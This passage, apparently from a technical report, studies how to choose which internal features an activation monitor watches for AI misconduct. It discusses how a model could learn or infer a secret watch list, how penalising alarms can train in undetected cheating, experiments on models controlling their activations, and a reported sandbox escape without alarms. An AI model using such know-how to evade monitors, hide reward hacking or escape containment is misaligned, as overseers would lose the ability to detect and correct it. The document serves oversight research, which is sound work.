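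With a watch list, too, a model would probably gain more from learning what the monitor looks for than from learning that a monitor exists. This is only an analogy, because none of these tests involved a list of internal features.

### How a list could become known

One way a model could learn the list is by working it out from a predictable selection rule. Greedy selection with a fixed tie-breaking rule gives the same list every time from the same dictionary, cases and budget. If all three are public, as they could be for an open-weight model with a published dictionary, anyone can rebuild the list. For a closed model, an outsider lacks the activations, but an AI agent working on the company's own research may have access to the code or the saved results. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that AI systems already help speed up AI research and development.

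A list can also reach the model through its training text. Papers from Anthropic and Google describe the form of their monitors, including how they combine scores across tokens, and later models may train on those papers. These descriptions can make a model aware of monitoring and help it narrow down the possible lists. A leaked list of labels is probably more useful to a model than a leaked list of latent numbers. A model that has never seen the dictionary can't interpret a latent's number, but it may be able to connect a label such as "planning to deceive the user" with its own processing.

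If an alarm stops an answer halfway, the model or its user learns that something in the preceding text triggered it. An alarm that only adds an entry to a private log reveals nothing until someone acts on the entry.

The remaining way for the model to learn about the list is through training that rewards low monitor scores. Unlike the other routes, this training puts the information into the weights without the model ever having to detect it.

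### Training on the monitor's scores

Suppose a company rewards a model for completing tasks and subtracts a penalty whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Training strengthens whatever led to a high reward, whether the model avoided the penalty by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways that don't activate the watched features.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the model can handle a task in three ways. Working honestly earns a reward of 0.5, cheating and raising an alarm earns 0 (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 1), and cheating without raising an alarm earns 1. At the start, the model works honestly in 90% of cases, cheats and raises an alarm in 9.9%, and cheats without an alarm in 0.1%. Each round of training multiplies each share by e^(reward/10), then rescales the shares to total 100%.

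| | Start | After 100 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 90% | 86% | 4% |
| Cheating that raises an alarm | 9.9% | 0.06% | Almost 0% |
| Cheating that raises no alarm | 0.1% | 14% | 96% |

After 100 rounds, total cheating has risen from 10% to 14%, but alarms have almost disappeared, which could be mistaken for success. The undetected kind of cheating spreads because it earns the most. Nothing in the calculation represents awareness, a plan or a wish to hide.

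The penalty slows the spread of cheating, but it also removes evidence the overseer could use to correct the tasks. Without it, cheating would have spread even faster, reaching nearly all cases after 200 rounds, but the monitor would have raised an alarm on about 99% of them.

The result assumes that the model can cheat without activating the watched features and that cheating is rewarded more than honest work. If the model couldn't cheat that way, the penalty would work as intended and leave only honest work. If honest work were rewarded as much as cheating, undetected cheating would stay near 0.1%. Neither assumption is easy to verify in a real model, but it is worth improving the tasks anyway so that honest work is well rewarded.

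Google has reported a similar effect with written reasoning. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the characteristics of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

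That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The incident did not concern internal features, though. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still carry out the hack, but it may be unable to do so without some internal features. Penalising those features might therefore reduce the behaviour. But researchers have shown that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors, so an overseer can't rely on the watched features being necessary.

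A company may also apply this pressure unintentionally. If it fine-tunes the model only on conversations that raised no alarm, it favours both good behaviour and behaviour the monitor misses. Releasing the version of a model that raises the fewest alarms has the same effect, but more weakly. A choice among eight versions can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the list.

### How much a secret list hides

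Entropy, used earlier to choose features, can also measure how much a model would have to learn about the list. If the overseer picks 10 features from 1,000 uniformly at random, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible lists. The entropy of the list is the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 78 bits.

Suppose the model learns only whether each case raised an alarm, and 1% of cases do. Each outcome has an entropy of 0.081 bits, the same as the earlier label that was "deceptive" in 1% of cases. An outcome can't reveal more about the list than its entropy, so T outcomes reveal at most 0.081·T bits. Identifying the whole list takes 78 bits, and therefore at least 78/0.081, or about 960, outcomes on average. The real number would be higher, because an outcome also depends on the text of the case, and two different lists will often give the same result.

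Richer or more frequent signals reduce the minimum.

| What the model learns from each case | Most it can reveal (bits) | Minimum outcomes to identify the list |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm or no alarm, with alarms on 1% of cases | 0.081 | 960 |
| The same, plus which of 500 equally likely tokens raised the alarm | 0.17 | 460 |
| Alarm or no alarm, with alarms on 10% of cases | 0.47 | 170 |
| Alarm or no alarm, with alarms on 50% of cases | 1 | 78 |

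The alarm rate that matters is the one for cases whose outcomes reach the model, not for all traffic. Someone who keeps submitting borderline requests could push this rate towards 50%.

The model also needs some way to accumulate outcomes. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed and each conversation starts afresh, so ten outcomes in one conversation, at a 1% alarm rate, give it less than one bit of information. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can collect more. Training on a million cases at the same alarm rate could provide up to 81,000 bits, about a thousand times the information in the list. Keeping the list secret therefore offers little protection if the company trains the model on the alarms.

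The 78 bits apply only to a random choice. The relevant figure is the entropy of the list given everything else the model knows. If the model knows the selection rule, the dictionary, the cases and the budget, that entropy is zero. If it instead knows that the overseer used one of 4 selection methods, one of 16 dictionaries and one of 8 budgets, there are at most 512 possible lists. The entropy is then at most 9 bits, and the minimum falls to about 110 outcomes.

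A model may not need to learn the whole list. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to 100 that include all ten watched features takes about 34 bits of information, which requires at least 420 outcomes at a 1% alarm rate. The model could also do without any outcomes if all ten features respond to the same concept, because anything that weakens its representation of that concept lowers all ten activations, whether or not the model can identify the features.

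A list chosen with high entropy can still fail to detect a behaviour. If a behaviour affects only five of the 1,000 candidate features, a random list of ten has a 95% chance of including none of them. The behaviour would then usually go undetected even if the model had no information about the list. A randomised list is useful only if most of the features it could include are good detectors.

### Neurofeedback experiments

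A model that knew the list would still have to change the features on it to evade monitoring. Researchers have used neurofeedback to test whether models can do this. In neuroscience, people undergoing neurofeedback see a score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. With language models, researchers compute the score from the model's activations and put it into the conversation.

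In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral actions. They labeled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along one chosen direction. The model then had to write a new sentence matching a given label, and its activations usually shifted to match that label. The effect was largest for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and weaker for directions with no clear meaning, especially those that accounted for little of the variation in the activations.

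In a harder version, the researchers supplied the final sentence, so the model could not choose its words. The model still had some control, but much less. In both versions, control tended to be stronger in larger models and in deeper layers. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control a set of directions much smaller than the full space of activations.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) gives a simpler explanation. The text of the examples shows that label 1 goes with kind actions, and a model that writes a kind sentence will have the matching activations without any special access to them. Supplying the final sentence for the model doesn't rule this out, because the model may still have been preparing to write a kind one.

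Their own test removed those clues. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times, and after each repetition it received a score from 0 to 100, with no explanation of what the score measured. In some sessions the researchers reversed the score, and in others they made it random. If the model controlled the feature, its activations should have moved in opposite directions under the normal and reversed scores. For sentiment at the middle layer, they drifted in the same direction in all three conditions.

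Across four models, three kinds of sentence and five depths, 45 of 120 statistical tests showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Half of the tests measured what the model reported about the sentence, not its activations. For sentiment, 24 of 40 tests were significant, compared with only 8 of 40 for true and false statements. All the effects were smaller than half a standard deviation. Aoki and colleagues found no reliable control, but their probes were a noisy target, with an average accuracy of only 73%.

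*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) separated skill at the task from a model's access to its own activations by having one model write the sentences and computing the score from another's activations. It used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text, and scaled each so that 100 points covered nearly the whole normal range. Gemma 4 31B moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. But both moved other models' scores about as much as their own, so they had probably learned from the feedback which sentences worked.

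When the sentence was held fixed, seven of ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, the gap in scores between instructions to raise and to lower them reached 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points after 30 turns.

Baldelli and colleagues then used probes for deception, falsehood and four other properties on sentences that the probes already flagged. On average over the six probes, none of the eight models learned to lower the scores as instructed. One had some success at raising them. Letting the models reason first had no lasting effect. In half the sessions, the instructions named the property and suggested a way to move the score, but if anything this made the models do worse. This is direct evidence that knowing what a monitor detects doesn't give a model control over it.

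Over a session, the probes' scores on the same sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. For the models tested, this drift is a much bigger problem for an overseer than deliberate control.

### Control on instruction, and larger models

The neurofeedback experiments used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters and tested what a model can learn within one conversation. A frontier model or a model given feedback during training might do better. As of December 2026, no neurofeedback experiment on a frontier model appears to be public.

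*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude models on a simpler task, in which the researchers named a concept and asked the model to think about it, or not to, while copying an unrelated sentence. It found that the models could shift their activations towards the named concept. Some prompts gave no direct instruction and only promised a reward or a punishment for thinking about the concept.

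*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Nearly all could strengthen a concept on request and adjust how strongly it appeared, and most could bring it back down to its normal level. In simple tasks, this control sometimes changed what activation monitors detected. No model could confine the change to a particular layer.

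Larger models did not consistently have more control. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.54, and the best was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller ones. Within most families, newer models scored lower. For two models with public training checkpoints, however, the score rose during training, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training was designed to raise it. An overseer therefore can't infer a new model's control from its size or general ability.

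These results seem to conflict with Baldelli's, where no model could lower a monitor's score even when the instructions named the property. Differences in the text probably explain this. In the copying task, the sentence has nothing to do with the concept, so the model only has to avoid adding the concept. Baldelli's sentences expressed what the monitor detects, so the model would have had to suppress a response to its own words. A monitor for false statements is closer to Baldelli's case, while a monitor for hidden intentions may be closer to the copying task, because the text need not mention those intentions.

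Some models can learn to read their internal states, which is a different skill from changing them. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6 27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had just lied. Qwen reached an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models given the same training data about Qwen reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that Qwen drew on its own computation. This kind of access can help an overseer, but the study did not test whether it lets a model control its features.

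For frontier models, most of the evidence concerns monitors that read text or actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. In a simulated sandbox with weak protection, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, so the result doesn't show whether an activation monitor would have caught the escapes. But an overseer has to rely more on internal features as models become able to work out more without writing it down.

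### Testing a particular model

An overseer can test how awareness of monitoring affects a model by running the same tasks with and without truthfully telling it that a monitor is reading its activations, then comparing its behaviour and the alarms. Fewer alarms are reassuring only if an independent check, such as a review of the finished work, shows that misbehaviour fell too. Comparing alarms with an independent check can also reveal whether training on monitor scores has reduced alarms without reducing misbehaviour.

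To test what the model can learn about the list, the overseer can give it everything it might have seen, including papers, documentation and any code it can reach, and ask it to guess which 10 of the 1,000 candidate features are on the list. Random guessing gets 0.1 right on average, and the chance of getting three or more right is about one in 12,000. The model might do badly on purpose, so the overseer should also run the test on a second model and on a simple program that applies the published selection rules. If any of the three does much better than chance, the list is predictable.

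A test of whether the model can control the features on the list needs to use those same features, keep the text fixed, and include reversed and random scores. Baldelli and colleagues regard neurofeedback as a way to estimate an upper bound on the threat, because it makes evasion artificially easy. Aoki and colleagues more cautiously note that failing their test does not show that a model lacks this ability, which seems right for a model that has good reason to fail.

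The overseer should then estimate how many bad cases any shift in scores would cause the monitor to miss. If the scores of bad cases are spread evenly over the 40 points above the alarm threshold, lowering every score by 2 points lets 5% of them through. The same shift would let through far more if most bad cases scored just above the threshold.

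## Choosing features when the model may know the list

A list chosen for its average detection rate works well only while the mix of misbehaviour stays the same. An outside attacker who knows which kinds of misbehaviour the list misses can switch to those, and a capable model might do the same. Training that rewards undetected cheating also pushes the model towards misbehaviour the list misses, even if the model never learns that a list exists.

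The weights in that average come from past cases. An informed opponent in effect puts all the weight on the behaviour with the lowest detection rate, so the overseer should choose features that maximise that rate.

### Three kinds of misconduct

In the earlier example with twelve bad cases, suppose a coding agent altered tests in cases 1–6, copied a solution from version history in cases 7–10, and obeyed a planted instruction in cases 11 and 12. With the duplicates B and C removed, only feature A catches the altered tests, only D catches the copied solutions, and only E catches the obeyed instructions. Suppose also that only two features can now be monitored.

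Watching features A and D catches ten of the twelve cases but misses every planted instruction. Every other pair also misses one kind of case completely, so no pair is guaranteed to catch anything if the opponent knows which pair is in use. The overseer can do better by choosing the pair at random and keeping the choice secret, even if the opponent knows the probability of each pair being chosen.

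| Strategy | Average over the twelve cases | Lowest rate for any kind, draw hidden | Lowest rate for any kind, draw known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A and D | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Always A, plus D or E with equal probability | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Any of the three pairs with equal probability | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Always A, D and E (three places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No strategy for filling a two-place list can guarantee more than a 67% chance of catching the misconduct. Let q_A, q_D and q_E be the probabilities that features A, D and E are on the list. The list holds at most two features, so q_A + q_D + q_E ≤ 2, and the smallest of the three is at most 2/3. An opponent who knows these probabilities picks the kind of misconduct whose feature is least likely to be on the list.

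If the draw leaks with probability h, the guarantee falls to (1 − h)·2/3. Adding a third feature to the list helps more here than any amount of secrecy, because A, D and E together catch everything even if the opponent has read the list. An overseer should therefore check whether the list has room for a full cover before setting up a random draw.

### One fixed list for the worst case

Greedy selection can do very badly when the goal is to maximise the lowest detection rate across behaviours. Suppose there are two behaviours and only two features can be monitored. One feature catches all of the first behaviour and none of the second, another does the reverse, and two weak features each catch a different 1% of both. Adding either strong feature first leaves the lowest rate at zero, so greedy selection picks the two weak ones and reaches 2%, when the two strong ones would have reached 100%.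 This example comes from *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, who also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that stays within the budget can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case value, however small.

Their algorithm, SATURATE, gets around this by letting the list grow. It searches for the highest detection rate c that every behaviour can reach:

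1. Set c halfway between the highest target met so far (0% at the start) and the lowest target missed so far (100%).
2. Cap each behaviour's detection rate at c and average the capped rates. The average is submodular, and it equals c only when every behaviour has reached c.
3. Add features greedily until the average reaches c.
4. If this took at most αk features, where α ≥ 1 is the allowed overrun, save the list and raise the target. Otherwise lower the target.
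5. Repeat until the two limits are close together. Ten to fifteen rounds were usually enough.

The cap stops a common behaviour from dominating the choice, because detections above c don't count. With three places and no overrun, the first target in the example is 50%. At this target, feature B scores as well as A, because B catches five of the six altered-test cases and the cap removes the difference between them. Once the target rises to 87.5%, only A is good enough, and the search ends with A, D and E. With two places, no target above zero can be reached.

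SATURATE's list is at least as good in the worst case as the best list of k features if α is large enough. When the objectives count cases, α has to be 1 + ln(N), where N is the most cases that any single feature catches across all behaviours. If N is 60, α is 5.1, so SATURATE could need 102 features to match the best list of 20. Krause, McMahan and colleagues show that efficient algorithms are unlikely to improve much on this factor.

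SATURATE did well in experiments even with no overrun allowed, which gives up the guarantee. The task was to choose among 167 rainfall measurement sites to minimise the largest remaining uncertainty at any site. SATURATE did far better than greedy selection. With 30 or more sites it also beat simulated annealing, the standard method in that field, and on larger problems it was five to ten times faster.

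The journal version, *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008), extends the method to features that take different amounts of resources to monitor and to trade-offs between the average and the worst case. An overseer whose specification already sets a minimum detection rate for each behaviour can skip the search. The overseer need only cap the detection rate counted for each behaviour at its minimum, add features greedily until all the minimums are met, and use any remaining places to raise the average.

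### A random mixture of lists

SATURATE assumes that the opponent sees the finished list. If the draw can stay hidden, a mixture of lists may guarantee more for the same budget. Krause, Roper and Golovin (2011), in *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments*, introduced an algorithm called RSense for finding one. Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, describes it as a repeated game between a learning opponent and a greedy defender:

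1. Give every kind of misconduct the same weight.
2. Choose k features greedily to maximise the weighted detection rate.
3. Reduce the weights of the kinds that this list catches, so that the missed kinds count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep all the lists.
5. In use, draw one of the lists at random.

In the three-kinds example, suppose step 3 halves the weights. The first round picks A and D, which leaves the weights at ½, ½ and 1. The second round picks E and, after a tie, A, which leaves them at ¼, ½ and ½. The third round picks D and E, and all three weights are equal again. Each possible pair has then been picked once, which gives the best possible mixture.

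In general, this method reaches about 63% of the best worst-case rate that any mixture could achieve, the same factor as ordinary greedy selection. It has to track a weight for every scenario, which is easy for a thousand recorded cases but impractical for, say, the more than a billion combinations of 30 ways to vary a jailbreak. Wilder's own algorithm can handle such problems if there is a quick way to find the worst scenario for a given set of odds, but its guarantee falls to (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%.

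About 500 lists drawn from the ideal mixture are enough to keep the detection rate for each of 1,000 scenarios within ten percentage points of its intended value, with 95% confidence. The number of lists needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of scenarios. Someone still has to check and calibrate every feature on any of the lists.

### Inspecting in rotation

A simpler way to build a mixture comes from work on gas pipelines, where a utility has a few portable leak detectors and many places to put them. Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, first find the smallest set of locations that covers every component of the network. The utility then rotates its detectors among these locations so that each location has a detector for the same share of the time.

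Let n* be the size of the smallest set of features that together catch every case on the watch list. If the monitor watches k of these features at a time, chosen uniformly at random, it watches each one with probability k/n*, so it catches any listed case with at least that probability.

The opponent's choice of cases sets the upper limit. Let m* be the size of the largest set of cases in which no feature catches more than one. If the opponent picks a case from this set uniformly at random, any k features catch at most k of the m* cases, so no strategy can guarantee more than k/m*. In the example, cases 2, 7 and 11 form such a set even with B and C back among the candidates, so n* and m* are both 3 and the best guarantee is exactly 2/3.

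The two numbers often differ. If 40 features cover every case, m* is 32, and 20 features are watched at a time, the best guarantee is between 50% and 62.5%. Dahan and colleagues found that standard software can compute both numbers for large benchmark networks, although the problems are hard in theory.

They also prove that, as long as the opponent attacks fewer than m* components at once, the best detection rate doesn't depend on how many it attacks. An overseer can therefore plan without guessing how many a model would attack. But the analysis assumes a detector never misses an attack within its range. If each feature catches only 80% of the cases it should cover, the guarantee falls to 0.8·k/n*.

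### Deciding what to build and what to run

Building a probe for a feature and running it are separate decisions. Labelling data and checking the probe can take weeks, while switching it on takes a configuration change. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, June 2026) studies the same division for security cameras, which are hard to move but easy to turn.

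The score of a set of installed cameras is the value of a game in which the defender chooses the best random schedule of camera directions and an intruder chooses the best random mix of paths. Greedy selection adds the camera that raises this score most. In use, the defender draws a new set of directions each cycle, for instance each day.

Tests of this method used a simulated building with nine rooms, 14 possible camera positions, four directions per camera and 50 intruder paths. On problems small enough to solve exactly, greedy selection averaged 92% of the best possible score and found the best installation more than half the time. Optimising positions and schedules together also scored higher than choosing either at random.

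The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. The guaranteed score is half of OPT − (B − 1)ε, where OPT is the best score, B is the number of cameras and ε measures how far the score departs from diminishing returns. Bhargav and colleagues prove an upper limit for ε, but it is at least twice OPT, so for two or more cameras that limit alone gives no useful guarantee. Their simulations suggest that ε is usually far smaller.

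It could be large for a watch list, though. In the three-kinds example with two features monitored at a time, building A and then D adds nothing to the guaranteed rate, but building E next adds 67 points. Greedy selection by game value would therefore have no basis for its first two choices. An overseer can avoid this by using SATURATE's capped average to choose which features to build and RSense to schedule them.

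### When some features stop working

An opponent may also disable features, or a model update may break them. The overseer then wants a list that still catches a lot after losing its β most valuable features. Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization*, give a short procedure:

1. Put the β features with the highest individual scores on the list.
2. Fill the other k − β places greedily from the remaining candidates, as though the first β did not exist.

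The first group protects the list against losing a feature. With the original five features, four places and β = 1, the procedure starts with A, then picks B, D and E as if A were not on the list. Losing D does the most damage, leaving eight of the twelve cases covered, and no list of four keeps more after its worst loss. Ordinary greedy selection stops at A, D and E, and losing A would leave six cases covered.

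The guarantee depends on the curvature κ, which is 0 if features never overlap and 1 if some feature adds nothing once all the others are present. SAE dictionaries are full of near-duplicates, so κ will usually be close to 1. The procedure then guarantees about 0.63/(β + 1) of the best possible value when β features are lost, which is 32% for one lost feature and 11% for five. Tzoumas and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that guarantees about 29% for long lists if β is at most √(2k), or 14 lost features in a list of 100.

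Both methods consider the loss of any β features, but the features on a watch list may not fail independently. If training weakens a model's representation of deception, every latent for deception may stop activating, so a second latent for the same concept would not serve as a backup. In *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues give SATURATE one more objective for each possible set of failures B: F_B(S) = F(S \ B), the value of the list without the features in B. An overseer could define one such set for each concept, layer and dictionary. Fifty such sets are easy to handle, whereas there are about 75 million ways to lose five features out of 100.

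### Features that an opponent can replace

Research on spam filters shows that selecting features can help an opponent. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) ranked words by how much their frequency differed between spam and ordinary mail, a measure that equals the difference in means for on-off features. They trained four kinds of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 of the top-ranked words, then simulated senders who could make limited changes to their messages.

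A spam filter generally had to track more words to reach its lowest error when senders reworded their messages to evade it. A short list leaves out many words that work just as well for a spammer as the listed ones, such as "cash" for "money". When spammers could substitute similar words, evasion was considerably easier than in the usual models of the problem.

One of their remedies is to merge interchangeable words into one feature that is active when any of them appears. This often worked much better than existing methods on one collection of email, but did relatively poorly on another. A second method, which chooses the classifier's weights while simulating the senders' responses, did better on all three data sets they tried and used more features as the simulated senders became stronger.

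Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, build the opponent into the selection itself. They choose m features to maximise

G + λS,

where G is accuracy on unaltered mail and S is the average number of words a spammer must change to get a message through. The weight λ sets how much accuracy to give up for security. At each step, the method adds the feature that raises the total most, which means retraining the classifier and simulating evasion for every candidate.

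They tested it with lists of 100 to 400 words from a pool of 500. On unaltered mail, it caught about as much spam as ordinary selection at a 1% false-alarm rate. On altered mail, it always caught significantly more, whether the simulated spammer knew the classifier exactly or had only a rough copy trained on 500 messages. But a spammer who knew which words were on the list and changed up to 20 of them could get past the filter almost every time, even with the rough copy.

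Zhang and colleagues also tried a substitute for S that takes less compute and measures how evenly a classifier spreads its weights over its features. Across 200 classifiers, it had almost no correlation with S, so a classifier with evenly spread weights is not necessarily hard to evade.

Reducing the number of inputs does not always make a classifier easier to evade. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) describes the literature as contradictory, citing work in which compressing the features by principal component analysis made evasion harder. The results may differ because compression keeps some information from every feature, while selection discards most of them.

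For a monitor with a separate threshold for each feature, the counterpart of S is the number of watched features that fire on a case, since all of them must drop below their thresholds for the monitor to miss it. The coverage objective that counts up to two detections per case therefore already rewards lists that are harder to evade, without simulating an opponent.

The experiments described earlier found that models have little deliberate control over their activations, unlike spammers, who can replace any word. Training could still cause a model to replace the watched features with others. The best defence is to watch features that the misbehaviour depends on. An overseer can test for this by setting a group of related latents to zero and checking whether the model still misbehaves. If it does, training that penalises those latents may remove them without stopping the misbehaviour.

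A more direct test is to train a copy of the model, which the company never deploys, to misbehave without raising alarms. The cases it produces can then become another behaviour for SATURATE to cover. This tests one way of getting around the list, and another training run may find a different one.

### Rotation

Rotating features to reduce false alarms is rarely worthwhile. Suppose 100 independent features must keep their combined false-alarm rate to 1%. The overseer can run all of them at 0.01% each, or a random half of them at 0.02% each. If a bad case raises one feature by four standard deviations, monitoring that feature detects the case 61% of the time at the stricter threshold and 68% at the looser one. But rotation leaves the feature unmonitored half the time, so the overall detection rate is 34%.

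The same holds whenever loosening a threshold has diminishing returns, because halving a feature's false-alarm rate then lowers its detection rate by at most half. The stricter thresholds do need more calibration data, about 30,000 harmless cases instead of 15,000. Saving computation doesn't justify rotating a few thousand features either.

Rotation makes sense for resources that can cover only a few things at a time. A team of reviewers may be able to study only two kinds of misconduct in depth each week, or a slow second-stage model may have time for only two sets of questions per task. The overseer can then monitor the features that take little compute all the time and rotate the slower checks at random.

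The overseer should make a new random draw for each task and keep both the draw and the random-number seed where no AI agent can read them. If two of three checks run on each task, a model that commits the same kind of misconduct in three separate tasks has only a 1 in 27 chance of escaping detection every time. A single act still has a 1 in 3 chance of escaping, so the check for any kind of act that causes irreversible harm should always run.

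### Features held in reserve

Reserve features are detectors that the company keeps out of both training and the live monitor so that it can use them to check whether the live features still work. Suppose both groups catch 80% of bad cases before a round of training. Afterwards, reviewers collect new bad cases by examining finished work and find that the live features catch 40% of them, while the reserve features still catch 80%. Training has probably changed the model in a way that avoids the live features.

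If both groups fall to 40%, the cause is less clear. The misconduct itself may have changed, or the reserve features may be so similar to the live ones that both failed together. Good reserve features detect the same behaviour in another way, for example through a different layer or a probe trained on different data. Near-copies that greedy selection has dropped are easy to keep in reserve, but they are the most likely to fail along with the live ones.

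Keeping features in reserve leaves some good detectors unused from day to day. In the three-kinds example, putting E in reserve would leave planted instructions unmonitored, so the overseer should reserve only features whose cases the live list already covers. A reserve also becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose which version of a model to release, because this favours versions that avoid the reserve features too. The overseer should record every use and replace the reserve after a few such decisions.

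### Reviewing old cases with new features

A company that can recover past activations can apply next month's features to this month's tasks, so a model that knows today's list can still be caught later. In the example with three kinds of misconduct, the draw catches two thirds of the misconduct immediately, and a later review with all three features would find the rest. Later review helps with slow harms, such as a fault planted in code that nobody has released yet, but it comes too late for anything irreversible.

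Storing the activations takes far more space than storing the text. If 20,000 tasks a day use 10,000 tokens each, one layer of width 8,192 produces about 3.3 terabytes of activations a day, or nearly 100 terabytes a month. The text takes up less than a gigabyte a day. The company can instead keep the text and the old weights and run the model again when needed. For a model with 70 billion parameters, rerunning a month of these tasks would take about 24 days on one chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about one day on 24 chips.

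It is therefore usually better to save the complete text, including system prompts and tool results, and to store activations only for a small sample or for cases that need a quick review. Either kind of record may contain users' private information, so the company needs to limit who can access the data and how long it is kept. The retention limit also determines how far back the company can check for a new feature.

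### Misconduct that nobody has listed

All these guarantees apply only to listed scenarios. Dahan and colleagues assume that at least one location covers each component, Bhargav and colleagues assume a known set of paths, and SATURATE and RSense need a detection rate for each behaviour. If the agent in the example develops a fourth kind of misconduct that none of the five features responds to, no list or mixture will detect it.

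Training can also change how a model represents a plan. The plan might end up in a part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, or be spread across so many latents that none crosses its threshold. The detection rates given to the algorithm would then be wrong, even for kinds of misconduct on the list.

If a share u of future misconduct is of unlisted kinds that no feature catches, a guaranteed detection rate of r on the listed kinds falls to (1 − u)·r overall. With r at 67% and u at 30%, the overall rate could be as low as 47%. An informed opponent would try to use only unlisted kinds, which would make u 100%. Adding features for the listed kinds doesn't help catch the unlisted ones. Reserving some of the monitored places for raw probes and detectors of unusual activity gives at least some chance of catching them.

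An overseer can estimate how often a list will catch new kinds of misconduct by keeping every old version of it. Whenever reviewers discover a new kind, they can check whether the list in force before the discovery would have raised an alarm. If old lists would have caught three of the last ten new kinds, the best estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. This estimate may be too optimistic, because it counts only the kinds of misconduct that somebody eventually found.
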